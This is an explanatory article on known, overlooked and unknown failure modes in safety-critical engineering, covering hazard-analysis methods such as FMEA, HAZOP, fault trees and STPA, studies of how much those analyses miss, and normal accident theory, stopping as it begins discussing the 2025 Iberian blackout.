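# Known and unknown failure modes in safety-critical engineering, and why unforeseen hazards cannot be ruled out

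## What it means for a failure mode to be known or unknown

Safety-critical engineering deals with systems whose failure can kill people or contaminate land, such as nuclear reactors, airliners, spacecraft and chemical plants. Before a system goes into service, its designers search for the ways it could fail, estimate how likely each one is, and add protection. Some accidents still start from a cause the designers did not list. Engineers, statisticians and philosophers have argued for decades about how common those accidents are and how far any method can guard against them, partly because people use the word "unknown" for several different situations.

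A **failure mode** is a particular way in which a part or system stops doing what it should. A valve can fail to open, fail to close, or open at the wrong moment, and analysts treat these as separate failure modes with separate probabilities. The valve example comes from a 2013 glossary by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which also distinguishes the failure mode from the mechanism, the physical fault that causes it. If a pump does not start, that is the failure mode, and a short circuit in its motor winding may be the mechanism. Everyday engineering speech blurs the two, but the distinction matters because a list can include "pump fails to start" even when nobody knows about one of the mechanisms that could cause it.

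A **hazard** is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a tank filled past its brim. Others define the word more broadly. The NRC uses it for anything that could cause an undesired event, including earthquakes. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses it for any source of danger, such as the ocean, which is the same hazard to someone in a rowboat and someone on the Queen Elizabeth, though the risk is very different. Such disagreements are normal in the field. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) recalls that a Society for Risk Analysis committee set up to define "risk" gave up after four years.

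An **accident scenario** is a sequence of events from a first disturbance to harm. In the NRC glossary's example, a parachutist jumps, her main chute fails, her reserve chute fails, and she dies. Changing any of these events produces a different scenario, usually with a better outcome.

The **design basis** is the set of events that a plant is formally required to withstand. The NRC's *Design-basis accident* page defines such an accident as one the plant must withstand without losing the equipment that protects public health. A standard example is a clean break in the largest pipe carrying reactor coolant. Events outside the design basis may still be known. An older NRC page, *Beyond design-basis accidents*, uses that term for accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Analysts routinely study such sequences.

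When an operator describes an accident as "beyond design basis", it means the accident exceeded what the plant was designed to withstand, but someone may still have foreseen it. The tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear station in Japan in March 2011 was larger than the plant's design allowed for, but a nuclear station had flooded before. In December 1999, storm waves overtopped the dike at Le Blayais in France and disabled safety pumps. Nathan Siu, an adviser at the American nuclear regulator, counts that flood as a precursor of Fukushima, meaning an incident that contained part of the sequence of events in the worse accident (Siu, 2020, *PRA and Risk‐Informed Decision Making at the NRC*).

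### Three questions, in a fixed order

Kaplan and Garrick proposed that a risk analysis is an answer to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario then becomes one line of a table, with a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole table:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here N is the number of scenarios on the list. They disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance the same value. The NRC later adopted the three questions, as Siu notes, and they now frame most nuclear risk work in the United States.

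An analyst can ask how likely or how bad a scenario is only after somebody has thought of it. If a listed probability is badly wrong, a reviewer can find the figure and dispute it, but a missing scenario has no figure to dispute. Massie and Morris, in *Risk Acceptance Personality Paradigm*, drew the same lesson from hazard analysis on Constellation, a NASA spaceflight programme, where they found that assessors cannot model what they do not know. Kaplan later added a small "c" to the formula, for "complete", and then softened it to mean all possible scenarios "or at least all the important ones". The softer wording helps less than one might hope, because nobody can dismiss a scenario as unimportant before thinking of it.

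Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase an early objection to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accident risks at American nuclear plants. Critics argued that the true list of scenarios is infinite while any analysis is finite, so the real worry is whatever the analysts have not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this as a point about method. They reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because whatever people do instead also needs a risk analysis, which will have the same kind of gap. They are right that every option has an incomplete list, but the lists for a technology with decades of service and one still being designed may differ greatly in how much they leave out.

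Their other answer was to add a last line to the table, an "other" category that holds every scenario not listed above it. This makes the list logically complete, though it does not tell an engineer what to design against. It also gives the analyst a place to enter a probability for the unlisted scenarios. Leaving the line out amounts to giving them a probability of zero.

### Chance and ignorance

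Two sorts of uncertainty run through any such table. The first is chance variation, which specialists call aleatory uncertainty: even with perfect knowledge of how often a part fails, nobody can name the day. The second is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, and people can reduce it by learning more. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, describe this as the usual division in nuclear risk work. (Probabilistic risk assessment is the calculation that adds up the probabilities of the listed accident scenarios.)

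Kaplan and Garrick explain the difference with a coin. Someone who has watched the coin for a long time can closely estimate what fraction of 10,000 tosses will come up heads, but is still guessing about the next toss.

Nuclear analysts further divide lack of knowledge into doubt about the numbers they put into a model, doubt about the model's form, and doubt about whether the model covers everything it should. The last is called completeness uncertainty, and it includes unlisted failure modes. The boundary between chance and ignorance is disputed. Bensi and colleagues mention ecologists who classify randomness as ignorance too, arguing that a process looks random only to someone who lacks information about it. Unlisted failures are gaps in knowledge on either view, and ordinary testing may not close them. Ten thousand trials of a switch will improve the estimate of its failure rate, but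 may reveal nothing about a cause that was absent from the test bench.

### A fuel tank and four kinds of failure

In an invented example, a pump fills a depot's fuel tank from a pipeline. An operator watches a level gauge and stops the pump when the gauge reads full. Once in ten years, on average, the gauge sticks, so its reading stays the same while the fuel keeps rising. Two automatic cut-offs guard against this. Each has a switch near the top of the tank that should shut off the flow, and each fails on 1 in 100 demands, where a demand is an occasion when it has to act. If both fail, the tank overflows and the fuel may catch fire. The cut-offs are layers of protection, because the second is there in case the first fails.

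If we compare the analysis of this tank, as it stood when the owner approved the design, with what can really happen, every failure mode falls into one of four groups.

Some failure modes are **correctly analysed**. In this example, the sticking gauge is on the list, and it does stick about once in ten years, as estimated. Correct analysis does not prevent this, but it let the owner choose the protection using the right figure.

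Others are **underestimated**, meaning that the analysis includes them but sets their probability or severity too low. Suppose the figure of 1 in 100 for the cut-offs came from dry inland depots, but this tank stands on the coast, where salt air corrodes the first switch. The analyst listed "cut-off fails to act" but gave it too low a probability.

A failure mode is **overlooked** when someone has already described it but it is missing from the analysis of this design. Suppose a technician tests both cut-offs in one afternoon and forgets to switch either of them back on. Other depots have reported this happening, but nobody on this project read the reports, so the analysts assumed that nothing could disable both cut-offs at once.

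The last group is the **unknown** failure modes, which nobody had described when the owner approved the design. Examples can only come from hindsight, because describing a failure mode before approval would take it out of this group. Suppose that some years later a refinery changes a fuel additive, and the new additive reacts with the seals in both switches and slowly gums them up. No chemist had reported this reaction at the time of approval.

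An **unforeseen** failure mode is one that is absent from the analysis of the design in question, so the term covers both of the last two groups. People on the project cannot tell the two groups apart, because neither appears in the table, but the remedies differ. A longer literature search or a telephone call to another depot could have turned up the forgotten switches. Finding the additive in advance would have taken an experiment, and somebody with a reason to run it, because nobody could have looked it up.

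The gummed switches also show that whether a failure mode counts as known depends on how finely it is described. The tank's list already included "cut-off fails to act". Kaplan and Garrick acknowledge that the entries in their table are categories, so that "pipe break" stands for breaks of many kinds and sizes. A broad entry can therefore cover a mechanism that nobody has thought of, and a failure rate drawn from long experience may already include a few such cases. But the tank's list did not include a single cause that disables both switches together, and an entry about one switch cannot make up for that omission, however broad it is.

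### Unknown to whom, and when

A failure mode is known or unknown to a particular person or group at a particular date. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is also relative to the observer. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that other people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach in for his letters, he would have said of course not, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

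Siu makes a similar point by treating the myth of Daedalus, who built wings of feathers and wax, as a safety case. Daedalus warned his son that flying too high would scorch the wings and flying too low would dampen the feathers, and he gave instructions on navigation. Siu sorts further scenarios, including mid-air collision and clear-air turbulence, by how conceivable they would have been to Daedalus, though a modern hang-glider pilot could name several of them.

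Here, a failure mode counts as unknown only if nobody anywhere had described it by the day of approval. This is a strict test, and a failure mode classed as unknown may have to be reclassified if an earlier description is later found in an archive. Browning, in *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects*, argues that many so-called unknown unknowns, perhaps most, were knowable beforehand, and that investigations of disasters commonly find that somebody on the project had the key piece of knowledge. Such findings are good evidence that the knowledge existed, but weaker evidence that a search would have found it in time, because investigators know what to look for and the project's managers did not.

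Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, popularized the phrase "unknown unknowns" at a press briefing in 2002, but people in American weapons procurement were using it by the late 1960s. In 1968 Lieutenant General William B. Bunker divided the technical problems of complex weapons systems into known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and in August 1969 *Fortune* ran a headline about Lockheed's "unk-unks". The philosopher Ann Kerwin supplied a fuller scheme in 1993. Smithson explains in *How can we know unknown unknowns?* that it pairs "known" and "unknown" in every combination, giving known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns.

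The boxes fit the four groups only roughly. A correctly analysed failure mode is a known known. An underestimated one is a known unknown if the analyst admitted doubt about the figure; a confident analyst mistook it for a known known. Bensi and colleagues report that nuclear analysts use "known unknowns" differently, for factors that they recognise but leave out of the model. Overlooked failure modes come closest to unknown knowns. Amanda Simpson, a former head of research and technology at Airbus Americas, writes in Aerospace America that these are knowledge and assumptions that exist inside an organisation but that its people do not consciously recognise, put into words or fully understand. One of her cases is the Mars Climate Orbiter, a probe lost because everyone assumed that all the teams were working in the same units. Unknown failure modes are the unknown unknowns.

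In practice people use that last phrase far more loosely. Massie and Morris apply it to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, after a piece of foam struck the wing during launch. Yet NASA already had a computer model for estimating damage from debris, and its engineers had a view of how hard foam could hit. They had identified the hazard but underestimated its severity, so it was an underestimated failure mode. Massie and Morris also apply the phrase to the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts during a test on the ground. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the investigation, told the Senate that the programme had studied fire in flight and had a procedure for venting the cabin to the vacuum outside if one broke out. Nobody had classed the ground test as hazardous, although the cabin was full of pure oxygen. The failure mode is better described as overlooked than unknown,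 because the team knew about the danger of fire but did not consider it for that test.

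## How engineers list what can go wrong, and how much the lists miss

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for what could go wrong, done before an accident. Engineers usually follow a procedure that prompts them to consider one item at a time, such as a part, a pipe or a command, and they draw on what they know to list how each could go wrong. They can miss a cause because no prompt covers it, or because nobody in the room recognises the danger even when a prompt does.

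The fuel tank from the previous section, with its sticking gauge and two automatic cut-offs, is simple enough to analyze with four of these procedures. The owner's analysis did not consider that a technician could forget to switch both cut-offs back on after a test, or that a new fuel additive could gum up the seals in both switches.

### Part by part: FMEA

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst records the ways each part of the system could fail, what each failure would do to the rest of the system, and usually how serious and likely it is.

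The tank's gauge gets several rows because it can stick, read high, read low or go blank. If it sticks, the operator keeps pumping and a cut-off has to stop the flow. Each of the two cut-offs can also fail to act, but its row lists little effect because the other cut-off is there to stop the flow.

Even when every row is correct, the analysis misses the forgetful technician. The form has a row for each part but none for two parts failing together. An analyst can add rows for pairs, but a system of only 20 parts has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so in practice analysts add the combinations they already suspect. The refinery that changes the additive also has no row, because it is not part of the tank.

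### Guide words: HAZOP

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from what the process is supposed to do. Engineers at the chemical company ICI developed it in the 1960s. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, describe it as the main way to generate accident scenarios in the process industries, with FMEA as a supplement that covers equipment reliability.

A team picks one section of the piping diagram. In the procedure that the University of Idaho teaches, they note what the section is meant to do, choose a quantity such as flow or pressure, and combine it with a guide word to form a deviation. The usual guide words include "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as" and "other than", so the team considers no flow, more flow, reverse flow and so on. For each deviation, they look for causes and consequences and check whether the existing protection is good enough.

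For the tank, "more level" leads the team to the sticking gauge. "Reverse flow" may lead someone to ask whether fuel can run back into the pipeline when the pump stops, which a row about the pump might not have brought up. "As well as" points towards the additive, since it makes the team ask what else could be in the fuel. They suggest water and dirt, and check that there is a filter. They get no further because nobody on the team knows that an additive can attack the seals.

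Rushton, Gowers and colleagues write in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that the guide words cover possible deviations thoroughly, but a team can still fail to recognise a cause or consequence of a deviation it is considering. The method has some built-in repetition, so a scenario missed at one pipe may come up again at the next, but the repetition also bores people and makes them less willing to suggest things.

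They also surveyed ten companies operating offshore installations and found that practice varied a great deal. One concern was that some companies' procedures dealt poorly with start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which are likely to be more dangerous than normal running. A HAZOP of the tank that covers only filling does not prompt the team to consider what could go wrong while a technician tests the switches.

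### Backwards from the harm: fault trees

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts with the harm, called the top event, and works backwards. At each step they ask what would be enough to cause the event above. They join the causes with an OR gate if any one of them would be enough, and with an AND gate if they must all happen together.

The tank overflows if the pump keeps running past the full mark AND the first cut-off fails AND the second cut-off fails. The pump keeps running if the gauge sticks OR the operator walks away. A cut-off fails if its switch jams OR a wire breaks OR the valve it controls stays open. The analyst stops at events they see no need to break down further, often because failure data exist for them. A later section explains how to calculate with the finished tree.

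Fault trees handle combinations of failures far better than FMEA does, because the AND gate makes the analyst write down that both cut-off switches have to fail. But the analyst then works through the two branches one at a time, asking what could disable each switch. The analyst will miss the forgetful technician, who belongs in both branches, unless somebody asks what could disable both switches at once.

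The choice of top event also limits the search. If the tank's vent gets blocked while fuel is draining out, the pressure inside drops and the walls can cave in. A fault tree that starts from "tank overflows" leaves out this collapse because it traces only the causes of an overflow.

### Commands and feedback: STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the newest of the four. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it because she thinks the older tools lead engineers to look for the wrong things. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) writes that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete now that computers run so much. STPA is meant to cover accidents in which every part works as designed, as well as those in which something breaks.

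The analyst first writes down the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Next comes a diagram of who controls what, with the commands going down and the feedback coming back up. The analyst then takes each command and considers how it could be unsafe:

- nobody gives it when it is needed;
- somebody gives it when it is dangerous;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
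- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons a human or machine controller might do this, such as an inaccurate model of the plant's state, and for reasons a correct command might not take effect.

In the tank example, the operator's command is "stop the pump". The operator fails to give it when the tank is full because the gauge still shows the old level. If the diagram includes the maintenance supervisor, one of the supervisor's commands is "put the cut-offs back in service", and the analyst can find the missing scenario by applying the first line of the list above. But an analyst who draws only the pump, the operator and the switches can miss the forgotten cut-offs as easily as before.

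The additive is harder to identify with STPA. The method prompts the analyst to ask why a switch might fail to act, and "the switch sticks" is an easy answer. But the analyst needs another source for the chemistry that makes both switches stick in the same month.

### How researchers measure what a team missed

Nobody knows how many hazards a system has, so researchers can't directly measure what share of them a team found. Instead, they compare the team's list with a stand-in for the full set, such as a file of past accidents, a second team's list or the results of another method. For a long time, few people did this. *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* notes that critics often called safety analyses incomplete, but that the criticism lacked a sound basis because there had been so little scientific evaluation of the methods.

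*Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports that studies that work back from an incident to check whether the analysis had predicted it commonly find that teams identified only half of the important scenarios.

A Finnish evaluation produced a similar figure. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They judged which of the factors contributing to each event HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have revealed in a plant-wide analysis. The share was 55% overall, 66% for physical causes, 49% for human causes and 33% for causes in management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

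Most accidents have several contributors, and a team could miss half of them and still list some version of the accident, so the 0.55 is not quite the share of accidents that a team would have foreseen. The evaluators also had the description of the accident in front of them when they judged what an analysis would have found. Knowing what happened makes it hard to judge fairly whether one would have thought of it, so the true share may well be lower.

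Jouko Suokas had already tested HAZOP more directly in a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*. Separate analysts worked on the same object without seeing each other's results, and Suokas compared their findings with those of other methods and with records of real accidents. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) give the figures in *Measuring Hazard Identification*. HAZOP covered 89% of the hazards within its scope that the experiments had found, but only 71% of those in the accident reports. Agreement between analysts reached 100% in only one of three studies, and fell as low as 50% once Suokas counted the deviations and standing weaknesses behind the hazards. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

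The score is lower against accidents than against other analyses, which makes sense because analysts who use different methods still share much of their training and many of the same drawings, so they tend to miss some of the same things. Suokas traced many omissions to the way people search for hazards, which he found was closer to a rule of thumb than an algorithm.

American accident investigations provide rougher evidence. *Data-Based Semi-Automatic Hazard Identification for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios* (Park, 2017) describes Kaszniak's review of 46 reports from the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious chemical accidents. Hazard analysis was directly at issue in 21 of them. In nine of those cases, nobody had done a hazard analysis. In eight, the analysis had not incorporated lessons from past experience, and in four it contained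 no credible scenario for the accident. The eight look like overlooked failure modes, as this report uses the term, while the four could be either overlooked or unknown. We can't use these figures to calculate how often hazard analysis succeeds, because the Board doesn't investigate the accidents that a good analysis prevented.

### Two teams, one system

Caseley and his co-authors had an unusual chance to measure how complete hazard lists are without waiting for accidents. Two contractors were competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Each produced its own hazard list, working from the same requirements and under the same safety standard. Independent safety auditors matched up the two lists halfway through the assessment and again at the end.

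The calculation comes from biologists, who use it to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, tag them and let them go, then catch a second batch and see how many have tags. If half the second batch has tags, the first catch was probably about half the population. For hazards, the first team's list plays the part of the tagged animals:

N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of hazards on each list, N₁₂ is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. At the end the contractors had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, so N = 40 × 41 / 35, or about 46.9. By this estimate one contractor had found 85% of the hazards and the other 87.5%. Halfway through, the lists had 46 and 40 hazards with only 22 in common, which gives an estimated total of nearly 84. The contractors had therefore found 55% and 48% of the hazards at that point. Some of those early hazards belonged to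 optional extras that the project later dropped. Without them, the midpoint figures were 67% and 49%.

The omitted hazards were ordinary. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only one listed inadequate ventilation. The contractors also disagreed about the severity of hazards they had both found. They gave the same rating to only 23 of the 35 shared hazards and rated two of them three grades apart, the distance between "negligible" and "catastrophic". Different designs explained some of these differences.

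The estimated total of just under 47 hazards, barely more than the 46 different hazards on the two lists combined, assumes that the teams searched independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that easy hazards can distort the result. Both contractors also used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects, so they probably overlooked some of the same hazards. If two teams analysed the fuel tank and produced identical lists, the formula would estimate that no hazards were missing, even if neither list included the additive. The calculation can estimate how many findable hazards are left, but not how many hazards neither team could have found.

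### What each method added at a Danish plant

*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes a Danish trial that compared risk analysis methods on a plant under construction. The unit boils methanol off a chemical product in batches. A team from the Risø National Laboratory and the company that owned the plant applied several methods one after another and counted what each added.

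They estimated that about 200 significant hazards could be found from the drawings. The HAZOP, which took one day of meetings, found about 35% of them. The next method, action error analysis, raised the total to 99%. In this method, the team goes through the operating procedure and asks what would happen if the operator did each step too early, too late, too much, on the wrong object or not at all. The HAZOP led to 12 design changes and the action error analysis to 23.

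The gap arose because the team did the HAZOP before they had the operating procedures. A batch plant has no single normal state, because a valve that should be open during one step should be shut during the next. Nothing in the HAZOP prompted anyone to think of a valve left open from the previous step, a failure that was easy to see once the team had the procedures.

So the 35% partly reflects the information the team had that day and shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of HAZOP. The order of the methods also matters, because the second is credited only with what the first missed. If the team had begun with the action error analysis, HAZOP might have had very little left to find. Still, the trial makes a good case for using more than one method, as the team concluded.

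The same project showed how much the prompts matter. The team had earlier done a HAZOP on a different version of the plant, using mostly blank forms. For the second version, they printed common causes and remedies on the form. On the equipment that the two versions shared, the number of potential disturbances identified rose from 9 to 19, and the number of resulting changes rose from 2 to 12. The team had more practice by the second round, so the form can't account for the whole increase, but they thought it helped most late in a long session, when imagination and patience were running low.

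*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compares the worksheets of 16 HAZOPs from similar Indonesian oil and gas facilities with the plant drawings, to see how many of the existing safeguards the teams had recorded. Completeness varied significantly with the experience of the session leader, and it tended to improve when teams repeated a study in later years. A team that overlooks safeguards shown on the drawings probably has not searched thoroughly for hazards either. But this is only indirect evidence about missing hazards, because there is no comparable record of hazards to check the worksheets against.

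### Whether STPA finds unknown unknowns

Supporters of STPA claim, with some reason, that it reveals "unknown unknowns" early in a project, when they are still cheap to fix. The Finnish figures show the older methods doing worst on causes in management and information, which STPA is designed to bring into the analysis. Pasman and Rogers credit Leveson's approach with bringing out coincidences and faulty interactions between components that are all working correctly. But the weakness of the older methods on these causes does not show that STPA finds what they miss.

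The tank example suggests that STPA is better at finding overlooked failure modes than unknown ones. An analyst using it has a good chance of finding the forgotten cut-offs, an overlooked failure mode that other depots had already reported, and finding it would be well worth the effort. The gummed-up seals are unknown in the strict sense, and the analyst would get no more specific than "the switch does not respond", which was on the owner's list from the start.

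To test the claim, one team could apply STPA and another an older method to the same system, with the same information and about the same amount of time. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) uses case examples to review STPA alongside fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP. Such examples can show what each method leads an analyst to examine, but measuring the share of hazards each method finds also requires a reference list that neither team has seen, such as a set of real incidents.

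Any scenarios that the STPA team found and the other team missed could be called unknown only if someone searched incident reports and the technical literature and found no earlier description of them. A longer list is also not always better. Pasman and Rogers mention a computer program for automatic HAZOP whose developers reported that only about 10 to 30% of the scenarios it produced were correct and useful. In the Danish trial, about 90% of the hazards that people identified still looked significant after construction.

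Changes are easy to make early, while the plant exists only on paper. The Danish team took less than a minute with an eraser and a pencil to move a splash trap to the other side of a sight glass on the drawing. But because they worked so early, they did their HAZOP without the operating procedures. An STPA diagram drawn at the same stage might well leave out the maintenance supervisor, because nobody has decided yet who will test the switches.

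### The car that would not start

An incomplete list would do less harm if its readers could tell how much was missing. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment that tested whether they can. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment again and gives the figures.

They gave college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

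Some students got the full tree. Others got a pruned one with three of the six branches removed, and the instructions told them that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Students who noticed what was missing would have moved its whole share into "all other problems". The students with the full tree gave 0.078 to "other", 0.195 to the starting system, 0.144 to ignition and 0.051 to mischief. When the last three were removed, "other" should have risen to 0.468, the sum of all four shares, but it rose only to 0.140. The missing share went mostly to the remaining branches. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 0.264 to 0.432.

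A second group of students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The researchers also showed the first pruned tree to professional mechanics, who had an average of about 15 years' experience.

| Who, and what was missing | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 0.078 | 0.468 | 0.140 |
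| Students: no battery, fuel or engine branch | 0.078 | 0.611 | 0.227 |
| Mechanics: no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 0.060 | 0.441 | 0.215 |

Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics did slightly better than that suggests, moving about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% and 28% for the two groups of students. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one, and most of the missing share still did not move into "other", even though the mechanics repaired ignition systems for a living.

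A follow-up study got the same result, and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures, from all causes together, were less likely. A short list can therefore make a system look safer than a long one would.

The researchers attributed this to availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Branches shown on the page come to mind more easily than missing ones. Two other findings fit this explanation. The amount of detail in a branch made little difference, since naming it was enough for people to estimate its share. But when the researchers presented the same problems as two branches instead of one, people attributed about 30% more of the failures to those problems.

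In the 1990s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler included such effects in a more general account called support theory. According to this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they judge a category more probable when its contents are spelled out, even though the category is the same.

Availability is probably not the only explanation. People may begin by giving every branch an equal share and then adjust, which would also explain why two branches together get a larger share than one. They may also assume, reasonably for most diagrams, that whoever drew the tree included the important causes. These explanations are hard to separate in this experiment, and more than one may be true.

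The "correct" values in the experiment are what other people said when they saw the full tree, and nobody compared them with repair records. The experiment therefore tests only consistency, and the answers were plainly inconsistent. That matters for the "other" line that Kaplan and Garrick added to their table of scenarios. An analyst who fills in that line by judgement, with a long and detailed list just above it, is likely to enter too low a figure.

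The findings also suggest a partial remedy. If naming a branch is enough, a list of headings such as maintenance, contamination and shared causes could help even when nobody has worked out the details. The causes printed on the Danish forms seem to have worked in much the same way.

### Deciding when the search is finished

None of the four procedures can show that the search is complete. An FMEA ends at the last part on the list, a HAZOP at the last guide word for the last section of pipe, and an STPA when the analyst has gone through every command on the diagram. A fault tree ends wherever the analyst decides that an event needs no further explanation. In each case the analyst has run out of prompts, but any number of causes may remain unlisted.

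*Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981) sets the standard that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated. This is reasonable, and a team can meet it by writing down what it left out, such as maintenance or anything beyond the site fence. It is much harder to know whether the team found every hazard of the types it did investigate.

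In the offshore survey by Rushton and colleagues, only a minority of companies recorded an entry for every guide word, including those that turned up no hazard. Some recorded only the items that needed action. If such a record omits reverse flow, a later reader cannot tell whether the team dismissed it or never considered it.

Fatigue can also end a search for hazards. The plant owner's engineers in the Danish trial advised against meetings longer than two or three hours. They also warned that a team that knows the technique works faster but may become superficial, because answering the same questions wears people down.

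When new hazards become rare, a search can seem almost finished, and engineers may be tempted to stop. At the Danish plant, for example, after the HAZOP and the action error analysis, the team checked their work against a list of accident causes drawn from about 2,000 case histories. Three people spent 20 minutes on the check and found one more hazard.

Checks during commissioning then revealed about twenty more hazards that nobody could have found from the drawings, which lowered the coverage of all the desk work to about 90%. That figure is correct only if Taylor and colleagues had found every hazard by then, and they were writing straight after start-up. Some of the problems were small, such as a drain cock placed so that hot water would hit a nearby pipe and splash the operator.

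Another was serious. A single fault in the control computer's output circuits could open the bottom valve of the still at any time and let out boiling methanol. The team had noticed the problem at an earlier meeting, but the action sheet was ambiguous, and they had fixed only part of it.

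## Why a list of failure modes cannot be proved complete

A team can answer every prompt in these procedures and still have no proof that its list is complete. People who study accidents give three reasons: small faults can combine in more ways than anyone can check, accidents can happen while every part works as specified, and engineers can have good grounds for a belief that turns out to be false. These reasons support different conclusions, though writers often combine them into one argument about complexity. Only the third applies to every system, including simple ones.

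### Small faults that combine

The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in a 1984 book. A **normal accident** comes from unexpected interactions of small faults in a complex, tightly coupled system. Perrow called these accidents normal because such systems are bound to have them eventually, not because they are common. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer notes that Perrow counted the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as a normal accident, but not the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas leak at Bhopal or the reactor explosion at Chernobyl.

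In Downer's summary, the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear station in Pennsylvania, began with a blocked water filter. Moisture leaked from it and tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cold water into the cooling system. Backup valves should have taken over, but they were shut. A light in the control room would have alerted the operators, but it was covered by a tag hanging from a switch above. That left a relief valve as the last line of defence. It opened as it should have, though Downer writes that it failed to, and then stuck open. An indicator light misled the operators into thinking it had closed. Cooling water escaped from the reactor as they struggled to work out what was happening, and part of the core melted.

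None of these faults was remarkable, and plants run every day with a few like them. Perrow used two properties of the system to explain how they could add up to a disaster. The first, complexity, depends on how parts interact as well as how many there are. In a complex system the interactions are unfamiliar, and operators often cannot see them or make sense of them in time. An autopilot is complex in this sense, but an assembly line with many parts is not, because the work passes from one station to the next and anyone can see where it has stopped.

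A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one event leads to the next quickly and automatically, and people have little chance to step in. An assembly line is tightly coupled because one stoppage halts everything. A university is complex but loosely coupled because the physicists can carry on teaching if the sociology department collapses. Perrow placed nuclear plants and large aircraft among the systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

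Part of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose that a billion different coincidences could each destroy a plant, and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a given year. No engineer would lose sleep over any one of them. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens that year is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.63

With only a thousand such coincidences, the chance would be one in a million. So the conclusion depends almost entirely on how many possible coincidences are dangerous, and nobody knows that number for a real plant.

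### Counting the combinations

Engineers can at least count the situations they would have to check. Ledinot (2021), in *CPS Engineering*, does this for a research design of a small cargo drone whose flights last up to about 20 minutes. The designers anticipated 35 component failures. The drone can respond to failures by reconfiguring itself in 30 ways, a mission has seven phases, and people can send the drone eight different commands. Multiplying these gives

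35 × 30 × 7 × 8 = 58,800

different contexts in which the drone might have to cope. Ledinot calls this an upper bound and says the true number is significantly lower. On the other hand, the count assumes only one failure per mission, and it leaves out wind gusts and icing, which can come on top of any of these contexts at any moment. The 35 failures make 595 pairs, so allowing two failures per mission raises the bound to 999,600.

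A medium-sized aircraft has about 6,500 component failure modes that the crew or the maintenance staff have to handle. These failure modes form about 21 million pairs and nearly 46 billion groups of three. An analyst who spent one second on each group of three, without a break, would need about 1,450 years.

With figures this large, nobody can check every combination by hand, but that does not prove that a list must be incomplete. The number of combinations is finite, however large. A computer can run 58,800 cases, and analysts can group many combinations because they have the same effect.

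A more serious difficulty is that the count includes only combinations of things already on the list. The tag at Three Mile Island hung where somebody had put it and happened to cover a light. Because the tag was not a broken part, a table of component failures would leave it out, even if someone checked every combination in the table. Ledinot similarly says that the drone has many more possible failure modes than the 35, some of them unknown.

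### The Iberian blackout of 2025

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 looks like a recent case of interaction, and the official findings mostly support this. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to a combination of factors, with no single root cause.

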